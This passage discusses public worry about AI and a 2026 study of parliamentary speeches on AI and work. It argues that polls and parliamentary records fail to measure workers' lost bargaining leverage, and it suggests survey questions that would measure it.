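Many people are uneasy about AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (AP-NORC, October 2026) found that 64% of American adults held that view, including majorities of both parties, while 8% thought AI was developing too slowly. The TUC cites figures that seven in ten people in Britain worry about AI's economic effects and 65% think large firms and investors will capture most of the gains. Some of this unease has already had political effects, with opponents of data centres winning local votes in the American midterm elections.

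Parliaments discuss the subject much less, and mostly in a different spirit. For *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) collected 1,514,950 speeches from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. They searched for terms related to AI and automation, then used a language model to identify the speeches that connected the technology to work. The model agreed with a human coder on 97.8% of a test set of 538 speeches, and it found 5,317 speeches about AI and work in the full collection.

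Such speeches rose from about two in every thousand in 2023 to almost six in early 2026. Of the responses speakers proposed, 55.2% were to encourage AI through investment and support for adoption, 21.8% were to regulate or restrict it, and 20.6% were to provide training. Only 2.3% were to compensate people who lose out, such as through income support or shorter working hours.

The parties disagreed most about whether AI was good for workers. About nine in ten radical-left speeches that took a clear view described it as a threat. Among conservative, liberal, Christian-democratic and radical-right parties, 80% to 86% described it as an opportunity, though around a third also mentioned a threat. The radical-right result is surprising, since other research links automation risk to support for such parties. Governing parties were more enthusiastic than opposition parties, even after Chueri and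 Törnberg allowed for ideology.

Speeches from the United States leaned strongly towards AI's opportunities, while a poll found that most Americans think AI is moving too fast. This gap fits the rival explanation for declining power, in which people see a problem but cannot get anyone to act on it. But the poll came six months after the last speeches, and someone can think AI is developing too fast and still want their country to invest in it. Politicians may also have changed their positions since the midterms.

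Neither the polls nor the speeches measure whether people know they have lost leverage, which is different from whether they worry about losing their jobs. Even people who believe big firms will take most of the gains may overestimate their own union's power.

The parliamentary study can't separate these ideas either, because its "threat" category covers job loss, insecurity, worse conditions, weaker autonomy, inequality and trouble acquiring new skills, with no separate code for bargaining power. Chueri and Törnberg do recognise the difference. They note that workers lose economic power when employers price their output against an automated alternative, well before any of them becomes unemployed.

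The closest questions in the polls described so far are whether unions will become weaker and how likely AI is to replace the respondent. Pollsters could measure leverage more directly by asking workers how much of their work their employer could still get done if everyone in their job stopped working for a month, and how much it could have got done three years ago. Managers at the same workplaces could answer too, and the difference would show how far workers' beliefs lag behind. Some organisers already ask part of this. Labor Notes advises workers to list the uses of AI that management plans and to decide together which are likely to fail and which threaten the union's power.
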